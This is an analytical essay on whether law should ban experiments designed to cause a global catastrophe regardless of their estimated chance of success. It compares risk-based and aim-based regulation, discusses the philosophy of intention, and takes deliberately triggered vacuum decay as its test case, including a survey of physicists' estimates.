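# Banning experiments designed to cause a catastrophe, whatever their estimated chance of success

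## What the ban would forbid, and where the question comes from

An aim-based ban forbids an experiment because of the outcome its designers are trying to produce, however unlikely that outcome is. Applied to the worst outcomes, it would forbid anyone from running an experiment designed to produce a catastrophic outcome, and a low estimate of its chance of success would be no defence. A catastrophic outcome is one that would kill most or all people, or destroy most of what could have value in the future.

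The contentious part of the ban is the clause covering experiments that experts think are almost certain to fail. Hardly anyone would defend an experiment that stood a fair chance of ending the world, but the proposers of these experiments expect a null result and so see no harm in trying. Writers on physics and philosophy have described a few experiments that might fit. One would try to crash the universe, on the supposition that it is a computer simulation. Another would try to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The ban would apply even if the experimenters showed that the attempt had only one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

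The rule is also narrow. It covers only experiments intended to cause a catastrophe, not those that might cause one as a side effect. For example, it would not ban a particle collider built to collect data about particles, even if some speculative theory suggests the collider might produce a black hole that would destroy the planet. If that collider needs regulating, it would have to be under a different kind of rule.

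### Three ways to regulate a dangerous experiment

The United States regulates rocket launches with a risk-based rule, which permits or forbids an activity according to the estimated probability and size of the harm. The 2019 text of the rule, which LegalFix reproduces, lets an operator launch only if the total risk to the public from falling debris, toxic release and blast does not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, or one casualty per ten thousand launches. The current version, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still measures collective risk in expected casualties. This approach suits rockets because engineers can estimate the odds from a long record of launches and failures.

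Biologists in the 1970s had no such record for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, so they regulated by type of activity, which didn't require them to agree on a probability. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how, in 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but other scientists persuaded him not to. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked for a moratorium on certain types of recombinant experiment, and biologists kept to it although they disagreed about the danger. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar decided that most of the work could resume under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly pathogenic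 organisms or toxic genes should stay off limits. Berg said decades later that the committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but that nobody could say it was zero.

Banning a whole type of experiment can forbid too much. *Should We Ban Physics?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a proposal from a conference on global catastrophic risks that, by his account, amounted to a ban on every experiment that creates a novel physical situation. (The proposer disagreed with that reading.) Under such a rule, he writes, "You can weigh a rock, but you can't purify radium". The rule would also forbid the Large Hadron Collider, because its collisions, though as energetic as those of cosmic rays, are not exactly the same. Marie Curie might have lived longer under that rule, but nobody would have had radiation therapy, and Yudkowsky thinks the real loss would be physics altogether.

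Regulation by aim would leave nearly all of this alone. One project it would forbid, discussed in an article in Scientific American, is an attempt to crash a simulated universe from the inside. The experimenters would build simulated worlds whose inhabitants build simulated worlds of their own, and so on, until the demand for memory overwhelmed the computer running everything. A risk-based rule would permit or forbid this according to somebody's estimate of the odds that we live in a simulation, that its computer has no protection against overload, and that our machines could overload it. A rule by type would have to forbid some broad class of computing, most of it harmless. The aim-based ban would forbid the project because of its stated purpose and leave the same computers free for other work.

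Several writers have proposed laws similar to this ban. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, argues for an international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Nobody has to die for it to be a crime. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where prosecutors need only show that the driver did the dangerous type of thing. But she still requires a minimum likelihood. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she disregards precise probabilities only when the possible loss is massive, prevention is not too costly, and the likelihood is significant, meaning that people understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it are building up. An attempt to crash the universe would fail the last requirement. Her own examples are a president who wrecks a climate agreement and a company whose sun-dimming scheme collapses,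 and neither is trying to end humanity.

The definition of ecocide in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide*, drafted for the International Criminal Court, likewise requires knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe environmental damage. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* is closer in spirit to the ban. It argues for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, because new technologies could soon enable many governments and private groups to cause extinction. It is therefore concerned more with real capability than with attempts that are unlikely to succeed. No published text appears to state the ban on catastrophic experiments in the form given above, so the argument for it must be drawn from debates about colliders, simulations and the vacuum.

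### Expected value and very small probabilities

If risk-based rules worked well for catastrophes, there would be little reason to want another kind. Most of them rest on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The physicist Adrian Kent supplied the standard example, in a critique of the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of the machine destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over its ten-year life. The world then held about six billion people. As Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out, the bound therefore allowed for up to

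2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The other possible outcome, in which nothing happens, adds zero. The figure is an upper limit, because the physicists had shown only that the risk was no higher than this. Still, AI Impacts quotes Kent's comment that nobody would let the experiment proceed if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people.

A probability that sounds negligible can thus fail an ordinary safety standard by a wide margin. Suppose a regulator took the limit for rocket launches and applied it to an experiment that might kill all of today's roughly eight billion people. The experiment could go ahead only if its chance of doing so were below about one in 80 trillion. Nobody can check a number like that against experience. It has to come out of a theory, and it is only as good as the theory. (Kent's own comparison, with the limits for radiation hazards, led to an even stricter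 figure.)

The Brookhaven case shows how widely the estimates can vary, even for one machine in one report. The laboratory's own reviewers derived upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe from the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays. The bounds ranged from 10⁻⁵ down to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, depending on how cautious the reviewers' assumptions were. These correspond to 60,000 expected deaths at the high end and about 0.1 at the low end.

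An older episode raises doubt about whether the chance of a catastrophe can be given a number at all. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, later told an interviewer that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, denied that any such figure had existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent went back to the wartime analysis and found nothing in it that could have yielded a probability.

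The size of the loss is no easier to estimate. AI Impacts multiplies Compton's three in a million by the world population of 1945 and gets about 7,000 expected deaths. If future people count too, and one accepts a published range for how many there might be, the expected loss is between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸ lives. If a risk-based rule uses the larger figures, it forbids almost any novel experiment, because there is always some chance that the safety calculation is wrong. The rule then becomes the ban on physics that Yudkowsky described. To avoid that, a regulator must either leave most future people out of the calculation or trust an extraordinarily small probability. The aim-based ban requires neither a probability nor an estimate of the loss, but it does require a finding about what the experimenters are trying to do, which brings its own difficulties.

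### From accidents to aims

The modern argument about experiments and catastrophe began in 1999, with press reports that the Brookhaven collider might make a black hole. Physicists put more effort into studying another scenario, in which the collisions would produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the planet. The figure of 2 in 100 million comes from Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that if these made dangerous strangelets, astronomers would see far more stars exploding. Using the same method, they found that the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN near Geneva, and wrote that it would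 presumably be advisable to improve the argument.

CERN commissioned further reviews over the following years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) judges that the physicists' 1999 statements were substantially mistaken, and recounts that CERN later stopped relying on Hawking radiation, the process by which tiny black holes should evaporate, as its safety rationale. The debate more or less closed when Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, that the collisions presented no danger. They still expected any microscopic black holes to evaporate, but they could also point to the Earth, the Sun and neutron stars, which had all survived natural collisions at higher energies. These changes of argument suggest that confidence in a conclusion can outlast the reasons first offered for it, though, as *Judicial Review of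 Uncertain Risks* grants, they do not show that the collider was dangerous.

Everyone in that debate was worried about an accident. Kent wrote of the chances of "inadvertently triggering a global catastrophe", and no one at Brookhaven or CERN wanted a strangelet. The difference between accident and intent matters for the evidence as well as for the ethics. The best reassurance about colliders was that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature without causing a catastrophe. Someone who is trying to cause one has a reason to look for conditions that have never occurred in nature, where that reassurance doesn't apply.

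In 2012 a group of physicists proposed a simulation probe, which is a test of whether the universe is a computer simulation. They would look for signs in high-energy cosmic rays. The philosopher Preston Greene objected in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that a successful probe might lead whoever runs the simulation to shut it down. He compared the plan to an imaginary collider experiment that would very probably find nothing, but might annihilate the universe if it succeeded. The physicists wanted knowledge, and a shutdown would be an unintended consequence, whereas the builders of the nested simulations in the Scientific American article are trying to cause a crash.

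Writers on vacuum decay have also moved from asking whether a collider might trigger it by accident to asking how someone could trigger it deliberately. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* discusses particle collisions at the Planck energy, far beyond any existing machine, as a possible trigger. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that cosmic rays could not have triggered it, then speculates about future colliders that could, by bringing many particles together at once in a way that natural collisions never have. The more recent post *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger the decay deliberately at around 25%, and calls it very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system. Its author worries that, if this is possible, a single advanced civilization could do it without anyone else's consent.

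Even someone who deliberately set off vacuum decay might not be aiming for catastrophe. Strumia also asks whether someone could control the resulting bubble and draw energy from it. An engineer who tried this would be hoping that the decay did not spread, and it is unclear whether the ban, as stated, would forbid the attempt.

Whether the ban is a good rule depends on four questions:

- What counts as an aim? The ban has to separate the builder who wants the universe to crash from the physicist who wants to know whether it could, and it has to say something about the engineer who wants only a small, controlled piece of the disaster.
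- Does the dilemma behind the ban hold? Its supporters can argue that an experiment of this kind either cannot work, in which case little is lost by forgoing it, or can work, in which case running it raises the risk of catastrophe. An opponent will look for an experiment that is worth running even though it fails.
- What does the aim add to the probability? If two experiments have the same minute chance of ending the world, and only one of them is an attempt to do so, a defender of the ban owes some reason for treating them differently.
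- Should anyone regulate very unlikely catastrophes at all? Some people favour probability discounting, which means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. If they are right, an experiment that is nearly certain to fail may be no business of the law, whatever its designers had in mind.

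## What makes an experiment designed to produce a catastrophe

An outcome is an aim of an experiment if the designers included some of the experiment's features in order to bring that outcome about. One way to find the aim is to ask why each part of the apparatus is there. This adapts a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held, as Frey (2023) explains it, that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Suppose an inspector asks why a machine brings a thousand beams together at one point. If the honest answer is "to start vacuum decay", then vacuum decay is an aim of the experiment. If the answer is "to get more collisions per second", vacuum decay isn't an aim, even if the engineers know that more collisions slightly raise the chance of disaster.

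### Foresight, recklessness and motive

People often foresee an outcome without aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard illustration involving two bomber pilots. One, the terror bomber, bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. The pilots are equally certain of the deaths, but only the terror bomber needs them. If the civilians had left town the night before, only the terror bomber's raid would have failed. FitzPatrick (2006) notes in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that many people use this distinction to separate terrorism from certain acts of war.

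Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk that a reasonable person would not take. The ban would not cover recklessness, unlike McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide.

Motive is the reason for wanting the outcome. One person might try to crash a simulated universe out of curiosity, and another out of pity for the people in it. Both intend the crash, so the ban would apply to both.

Wanting an outcome does not make it the aim of one's action. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a man named Louis who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates Louis so much that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, the ban would not apply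 to a physicist who dislikes humanity and runs an ordinary collider while privately hoping for a black hole, because nobody built the collider to destroy anything.

An experiment can be designed to cause a catastrophe even if the people running it hope it fails. This case matters in practice because people who propose catastrophic experiments mostly expect a null result. Suppose a team builds the best trigger for vacuum decay it can, hoping the trigger won't work, because a failure would be evidence that the vacuum is stable. The team is still trying to start vacuum decay, just as a locksmith who tests her own lock is trying to pick it even though she hopes to fail. Every feature of the trigger is there to make the decay happen. If the ban exempted this team, almost everyone it is meant to cover could claim the same exemption.

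### Purpose in the mind and purpose in the design

The locksmith hopes for one result, but her tools are designed to produce another, and the ban has to go by the tools. This also helps with a familiar objection to rules about intention, that they make an act right or wrong according to the character of the person who does it. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the objection rests on a misunderstanding, and avoids it by distinguishing a type of act from a token, which is one person's particular performance of it. For experiments, this suggests judging the plan, which any number of people could carry out, and ignoring the feelings of the person running it.

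The plan includes more than the hardware. The nested simulations that Scientific American discussed would run on ordinary computers, and only the program and the written procedure would show an intent to overload anything. An inspector would want to know what the team would count as a positive result and what they would change after a null one. People trying to crash the universe would respond to a failure by adding more layers of simulation, whereas a collider team would avoid any setting they learned made strangelets more likely.

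Designers can lie about a plan, so letters and private conversations still matter as evidence of what the plan really is. Inspectors can also misjudge intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In the entry's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track worker to save a rare wildflower. Many readers will feel that this person intended the death, but that a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people merely foresaw it. An inspector who already thinks colliders are monstrous could likewise mistake a feared side effect for the machine's purpose. Asking about settings and results should reduce this bias, though it won't remove it.

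### The closeness problem

Suppose the builder of a vacuum-decay trigger claims to have intended only to make a bubble smaller than an atom, and says that the laws of physics determined what it did next. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. The harm is so close to what the builder admits intending that it is hard to believe the builder didn't intend the harm too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp) opens with a line from the Talmud saying, roughly, that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then disclaim responsibility for its death. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney) describes the general pattern, in which what first looked like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect closely connected to it.

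The builder's excuse has some logical support. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a person who intends one thing need not intend another, even if they know the two are equivalent. So someone can consistently intend to create the bubble, know that it will end the world, and not intend to end the world. If the ban allowed this excuse, it would be useless, because almost any catastrophe starts with a small event that does little harm by itself.

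Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and the ones they have proposed would have quite different effects on the ban.

*Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) argues that philosophers have exaggerated this problem, and that the principle of double effect, which treats intended harm more strictly than foreseen harm, doesn't need a criterion of closeness. A regulator who took a similarly relaxed view might read each plan as written, and would then have to clear the builder if the plan ended with making the bubble. This may be tolerable in ethics, where other principles can condemn the act, but it would work badly in a regulation, because people would learn to write their plans that way.

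Other philosophers have looked for a criterion that picks out the effects too close to count as side effects. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks the closeness people feel in such cases is difficult, if not impossible, to state precisely. Counting an effect as intended whenever it is practically certain to follow would be too broad, because it would make the second bomber pilot a terror bomber and erase the difference between a certain side effect and an aim. The test's advantage is that the ban could use it without estimating the odds of success, since the question would be what happens if the experiment works.

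Warren Quinn was troubled by a case that Pruss (2020) explains, in which a surgeon crushes a fetus's skull to get it through the birth canal. Strictly speaking, the surgeon may intend only to make the head smaller, but Quinn found it implausible that this could make the operation permissible. He proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement. This test covers the surgeon, whom the traditional test may miss. Oddly, it does not cover the builder of the vacuum bubble, because the plan involves nobody else and would work just as well on an empty planet.

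*What have I done?* argues that the content of an intentional action depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it, and rejects accounts based on foresight, probability or closeness. Its view seems more promising than those. An arsonist who says he only meant to light the curtains has still set fire to the house, because that is what people understand by lighting the curtains and walking away. But nobody has ever started vacuum decay, so there is no ordinary understanding of what counts as starting it. The nearest substitute is physicists' understanding of vacuum decay as something that spreads.

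The ban does not need a general solution. A bubble of vacuum decay and the destruction of everything around it are earlier and later stages of a single process, as are infecting one person with a lethal, highly contagious virus and causing a pandemic. So the ban could treat people as aiming at a catastrophe if they deliberately start a process that they know would grow into one, and have built in nothing to stop it. This test is too broad to serve as a theory of intention. It might well imply that the second pilot, whose single explosion destroys both the target and the houses next to it, intends to destroy the houses. But its breadth does little harm in a rule limited to catastrophic outcomes, because few legitimate experiments require anyone to start such a process and leave it running.

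### Five cases, from a doomsday bomb to a ring of atoms

The clearest case is a hypothetical nuclear weapon from Los Alamos during the Second World War. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) repeats an account that the physicist Edward Teller kept a list of such weapons on a blackboard there. The last and largest had "Backyard" as its delivery method, because it would probably have killed everyone on Earth wherever it was set off. The ban would forbid testing such a device, since a successful test would be the catastrophe, but it would not forbid writing down the idea.

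The hardest case is a project to start vacuum decay and contain it as a source of energy. Strumia speculates that intense beams pressing on the whole surface of a bubble could hold it in, but concedes that "Control is not established". The engineers would be starting the process that the ban is meant to prevent, but their plan would succeed only if the process stopped. It seems better not to apply the ban, provided that containment is a real part of the design rather than a hope that the bubble will stop, and that the engineers would refuse to run the machine without it.

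This answer leaves a gap. A containment system that nobody has tried may be nearly worthless, and a risk-based rule might still allow the project because the machine would almost certainly fail to make a bubble at all. The alternative is to ban every deliberate start, contained or not, but consistency would then require closing any laboratory that grew a virus capable of killing most people, however good its airlocks were. Perhaps governments should close such laboratories, but that depends on how well the airlocks work, which is a question for a risk-based rule.

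A small change in settings can also change an experiment's aim. In Strumia's simulations, a slightly weaker wave of particles makes a bubble that dissolves, and a slightly stronger one makes a bubble that expands without limit. Two teams could run nearly identical machines, one to study bubbles that dissolve and the other to make a bubble that keeps expanding. The ban would cover only the second team, because the first would be risking a catastrophe without aiming for one, though its margin of error might be frightening.

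The ban does not cover experiments that test whether we live in a simulation, although Greene worries that they could lead to a shutdown. Such an experiment would be complete once the physicists had found the signs they were looking for in cosmic rays. A shutdown would require a further decision by whoever runs the simulation, and no part of the apparatus is meant to cause that decision. The ban would apply to a probe built to provoke a shutdown, for example by being as conspicuous as possible to the simulators, even if it used many of the same instruments.

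The ban also would not cover a collider run that people fear could create a strangelet as a side effect. Even if the chance of a strangelet were one in a thousand, the physicists would call the run a complete success without one.

A tabletop simulation of vacuum decay sounds dangerous only because of its name. In *Probing false vacuum decay and bubble nucleation in a Rydberg atom array*, Chao, Ge and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 rubidium atoms in a ring, and 24 in a further run. Each atom could be in its ground state or in a highly excited one, called a Rydberg state. Excited neighbours repel each other, so the lowest-energy arrangements are the two patterns in which every other atom is excited. The team shone lasers on every other atom to give one pattern more energy than the other. The higher-energy pattern represented a false vacuum, a state that looks stable but could drop to a lower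 energy, and the lower-energy pattern represented the true vacuum.

The team started the ring in the higher-energy pattern and watched short stretches of atoms, the "bubbles", flip to the lower one. The decay slowed as the energy difference shrank, as quantum field theory predicts. The simplest starting pattern did not follow the predicted curve, but a more carefully prepared starting state did in the team's numerical simulations. The team could also favour bubbles one, two or three atoms long by tuning the lasers. Because the ring conserves energy, its bubbles can't grow to fill even the ring.

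Chao and colleagues set out to produce something called false vacuum decay and succeeded, but the ban would not apply to their experiment because what decayed was only an arrangement of atoms. An official who went by the wording alone could easily get this wrong. Tangermann reported on the experiment in 2026 under the title *Scientists Experimenting With Quantum Effect That Some Fear Could Cause Chain Reaction*, and the full headline describes the reaction as one that destroys the universe. But the article itself describes the work as a simulation and quotes one of the physicists, Meng Khoon Tey, as saying that "we cannot test this theory on a universal scale".

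### Who decides that an outcome is catastrophic

Some people who might want to trigger vacuum decay would deny that the result was a catastrophe. *Vacuum Decay*, which reports a survey of 20 physicists, lists reasons a civilization might trigger it deliberately, including defence, glory, and ending suffering on an astronomical scale. For the last reason, it cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Boltzmann brains. These are observers that random fluctuations would form, with memories of lives they never had, if the universe lasted long enough. They might keep appearing forever after the stars have gone out, and many might suffer for the fraction of a second they existed. Vacuum decay might change the laws of physics so that they could never form.

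The post began as a joke, and its author was unsure how much of it to endorse. The author thought that triggering the decay now would be a disaster, because it would spread only at the speed of light and never reach most of an expanding universe. One commenter objected that brains formed at random should feel pleasure about as often as pain.

The ban would forbid the experiment whether or not the argument for it is sound. A catastrophic outcome is defined partly by a fact, which is that it would kill most or all people. Someone who favours vacuum decay out of compassion agrees that it would do that, and their belief that the deaths would be worth it is their motive. If the ban depended on the experimenters' own opinion of the outcome, it would exempt the people most likely to try, since hardly anyone would set out to destroy the world while thinking it a bad idea.

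If it really were best for everything to end, the ban would stand in the way, and its supporters should admit this. They can reply that people disagree deeply about the value of existence, and that no small group should get to settle the question for everyone else by experiment.

The other part of the definition, about destroying most of what could have value in the future, requires a judgement of value. This part matters when an experiment would kill few people, such as one that left everybody alive but unable to have children. Someone who expects the future to contain mostly suffering would say that little of value had been lost. In such cases the ban has to rest on the judgement of whoever makes the rule, and a legislature could reasonably be less sure of that judgement than it is that killing everyone would be bad.

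Teller's Project Sundial raises a different disagreement, because one could defend it as useful. In July 1954 Teller told advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two new bombs. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein 2021), the smaller bomb, Gnomon, would yield 1,000 megatons and set off the larger, Sundial, which would yield 10,000. The largest American test up to then had yielded 15 megatons. One adviser said that Sundial would contaminate the Earth. The physicist I. I. Rabi thought the proposal was probably an "advertising stunt", but Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place.

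*Vacuum Decay* cites Sundial as an example of a project that people could justify as defence or as a threat. It is hard to establish whether Teller saw it that way, since most of his testimony is still classified, and Wellerstein is inclined to attribute Teller's interest in ever bigger bombs to ambition. If Sundial was a deterrent, however, it would have worked best by never being set off, so building it would not have been an experiment designed to produce a catastrophe. Forbidding such a weapon would require a different rule, such as an arms-control treaty.

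A full-scale test of Sundial would have been different, because success would have meant the explosion. Even so, the ban might not have covered it, because the explosion might not have killed most of the people on Earth. Wellerstein cites a 1963 study suggesting that a 10,000-megaton weapon, detonated 28 miles up, could start fires over an area about the size of France, which would be one of the worst events in history. The adviser who spoke of contaminating the planet was giving a first reaction. The number of deaths is uncertain here, unlike in the case of Boltzmann brains, where people agree about the deaths but disagree about their value. Independent experts would have to estimate what a successful test would do, because the designers couldn't be relied on for this, and Teller would have been a poor judge of Sundial. The experts wouldn't have to estimate how likely the test was to succeed.

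### A working definition

An experiment is designed to produce a catastrophe if its designers gave the apparatus or the procedure some of its features in order to bring about a certain event, and that event, if it happened as they intended, would either

- be a catastrophic outcome, or
- start a process that they know would grow into a catastrophic outcome, with nothing in the design to stop it.

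Independent experts judge how much harm a successful run would do. Where the harm is a loss of future value, the people who make the rule decide what counts as valuable. The designers' hopes and motives don't affect whether an experiment counts as designed to produce a catastrophe, and neither does its chance of success.

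## Deliberately triggered vacuum decay as a test case

Vacuum decay is the clearest test case for the ban because success would indisputably be a catastrophe. As Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out, even a disaster that ripped the solar system apart would leave rocks, gas and dust that could form stars, planets and maybe life again. Vacuum decay would change the properties of matter itself. An attempt would also almost certainly fail with any current or foreseeable technology. Someone who would still allow this experiment has little reason to accept the ban for any other.

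### How a bubble of true vacuum grows

Quantum field theory describes space as full of fields, and particles as small disturbances in them. The vacuum is the state with no disturbances, where every field sits at its resting value. A resting value is stable against small changes if any small change would raise the energy. A ball in a hollow halfway down a hillside is stable in this sense, even though there is lower ground beyond the rim. Physicists call a state like the hollow a false vacuum, the lowest-energy state the true vacuum, and the rim between them the energy barrier. A false vacuum is metastable, meaning that it can last a very long time but not necessarily forever.

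Most of the concern is about the Higgs field, which gives other particles their masses. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, predicts how the energy of empty space would change if the Higgs field were stronger. Strumia explains that the best current measurements imply that this energy rises to a peak and then drops below its present level. The peak lies at about 10¹⁰ GeV, close to a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the energies tested there. It is also sensitive to the mass of the top quark, and within present uncertainties the vacuum could be stable.

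A false vacuum doesn't have to change everywhere at once. It can start to decay in one small bubble, much as gas comes out of a fizzy drink, which is the comparison that *Destroying the universe* uses. A gas bubble needs a surface, and the surface costs energy, while the gas inside it has given energy up. A tiny bubble has a lot of surface for its volume, so it dissolves again. For a vacuum bubble, let σ be the energy cost of each unit of surface and ε the energy released by each unit of volume. A bubble of radius R then has the energy

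E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

Doubling the radius multiplies the energy needed to form the wall by four and the energy released inside the bubble by eight, so the energy released is greater once the bubble is large enough. The total energy rises until R = 2σ/ε, the critical radius, and then falls. A bubble at rest shrinks and disappears if it is smaller than this, but grows by itself if it is larger, and the energy it releases drives its wall to nearly the speed of light. To make a bubble of critical size, an experimenter would have to supply the maximum total energy, 16πσ³/(3ε²).

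Okun (2002), in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, gives a slightly larger critical radius, 3σ/ε, where cost and gain exactly cancel. That is the right figure for a bubble that forms by quantum tunnelling, a process in which a system gets past a barrier without ever having the energy to climb it. Such a bubble needs no energy from outside, only luck. (Both figures assume that the bubble's wall is thin. Strumia thinks this is a poor approximation for the Higgs field, but a Higgs bubble faces a similar competition between an energy cost that dominates at small sizes and a gain that dominates at large ones.)

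The vacuum would decay on its own by tunnelling, which no rule could prevent. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though that is still a very long time away. The ban covers deliberate attempts to trigger the decay.

### What a trigger would have to do

If the peak is where current measurements put it, Strumia's calculation gives the energy needed as about 500 joules, which a 100-watt light bulb uses in five seconds. The difficulty is arranging that energy. Roughly 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, would have to overlap in a region far smaller than a proton and act together as one smooth wave. Giving each boson more energy doesn't reduce the number required.

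That is why smashing two particles together harder doesn't work. The collision would have to turn its energy into a thousand bosons, all in the right state. Strumia finds that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of bosons. Taking the exponent to be 1,000, which is the right order of magnitude, the chance per collision is

e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Even on Strumia's most optimistic assumptions, cosmic rays have collided at the relevant energies fewer than about 10⁶⁹ times, so the expected number of vacuum decays triggered this way is around 10⁻³⁶⁵. Some physicists had suspected that the production of many Higgs bosons might become much more likely at high energies ("Higgsplosion"), but he reviews the later calculations and concludes that it doesn't.

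Simply heating a region also fails, because heat raises the barrier as well as supplying energy to cross it. Decay therefore stays exponentially slow at any temperature.

The exponential penalty applies when a few particles have to turn into many. In his paper, Strumia therefore asks whether someone could avoid it by starting with many particles and bringing them together so that the Higgs field rolls over the barrier. He considers two schemes, both of which would need colliders enormously more powerful than any that exist, and calls the discussion "futuristic and unrealistic". In a 2026 update to the paper, he simulated one of them and found that a strong enough source could set off the decay. But he had chosen favourable conditions and made several approximations, and he says a full computation is needed to settle whether it would work. He also thinks the other scheme would run up against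 a basic quantum limit on how tightly colliders can pack particles, and he sees this as a safety factor built into physics.

A contained bubble would be hard to use as a source of power. A nuclear reactor can release only the energy in its fuel, but a vacuum bubble's fuel is empty space, so the release might be unstoppable. In one of Strumia's examples, the vacuum holds about 10³⁷ times as much energy per unit volume as nuclear fuel. The beams containing the bubble would soon use more energy than it had released, and closing it would take at least as much energy as it had released. To gain energy overall, the operators would have to let the bubble grow until its own gravity became significant and a black hole formed inside, then close the bubble and use the black hole's radiation as their energy source.

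An engineer who wants only a small, contained bubble of true vacuum would still have to let it grow to a size at which it is harder to contain before it became useful. Whether anyone could contain it at all depends on the depth of the true vacuum, and in the worst of the three cases Strumia considers, the bubble would be uncontrollable. He notes that people could in principle learn the depth beforehand from safe collisions of a few particles at very high energy. An engineer who skipped that step could hardly claim that containment was a real part of the design.

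### What the experts say about the odds

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports the first structured survey on the question. The team approached 105 researchers with expertise in the relevant physics and received 20 replies. Respondents put the probability that our vacuum is only metastable at 45.6% on average. They were then asked how likely it is, assuming the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce its decay, and the reported average was 18.8%.

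The answers behind the first average fell into three groups. Seven respondents said 70% to 95%, seven said 0% to 10%, and six said 50%, often as a way of declining to guess. In 14 of the 20 explanations, respondents accepted that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum but mostly doubted that the model holds at such high energies. Some concluded that the prediction was probably wrong, some that nobody could say, and others that it was still the best guide available. So the disagreement is largely over what to do with a prediction from a theory that one doesn't fully trust, and more data about the Higgs boson might not settle it soon.

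The answers to the second question were more lopsided. Eleven people said 0%, five said 90% to 100%, one said 10% and one said 50%, so hardly anyone's answer was close to the average.

The reported average of 18.8% also appears to be a mistake. Given those 18 answers, the average would be 25.5% even if the other two respondents both said zero. The paper gives a standard deviation of 42, which fits the individual answers but is impossible for 20 percentages with an average of 18.8. The true average is probably between 25% and 30%.

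Four of the people who answered 0% argued that if anything could induce the decay, it would have happened already, in the heat of the early universe or in the many violent events since. Three thought that the energies were too high or that quantum field theory didn't allow it, and two thought that an experiment acts only locally and wouldn't affect the Higgs vacuum. All five people who gave high answers argued that a sufficiently motivated civilization can do whatever the laws of physics permit. They mentioned artificial black holes and accelerators the size of the Sun.

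Neither side's main argument is very strong. The first assumes that anything an engineer could try has already happened naturally, which is doubtful for reasons given below. The second is persuasive mainly because of the words "arbitrarily advanced" in the question. The laws of physics can permit a state that no one inside the universe could bring about by any sequence of steps.

The sample has other weaknesses. It included only twenty people, from seventeen institutions, and the team doesn't present them as representative of physicists. Seventy percent of the respondents were from Britain or the United States, and researchers in China couldn't open the online form. The average answer to the second question rose to 36.3% when the team counted only those who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own judgement highly, so a few different replies could have changed the result a great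 deal.

Respondents were probably also under some pressure to give low answers. Several physicists declined to take part because they feared that the press would use the results to frighten people about existing colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect that some who did reply lowered their estimates, most likely without noticing. One respondent wrote that the survey reminded them of the people who had said CERN would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

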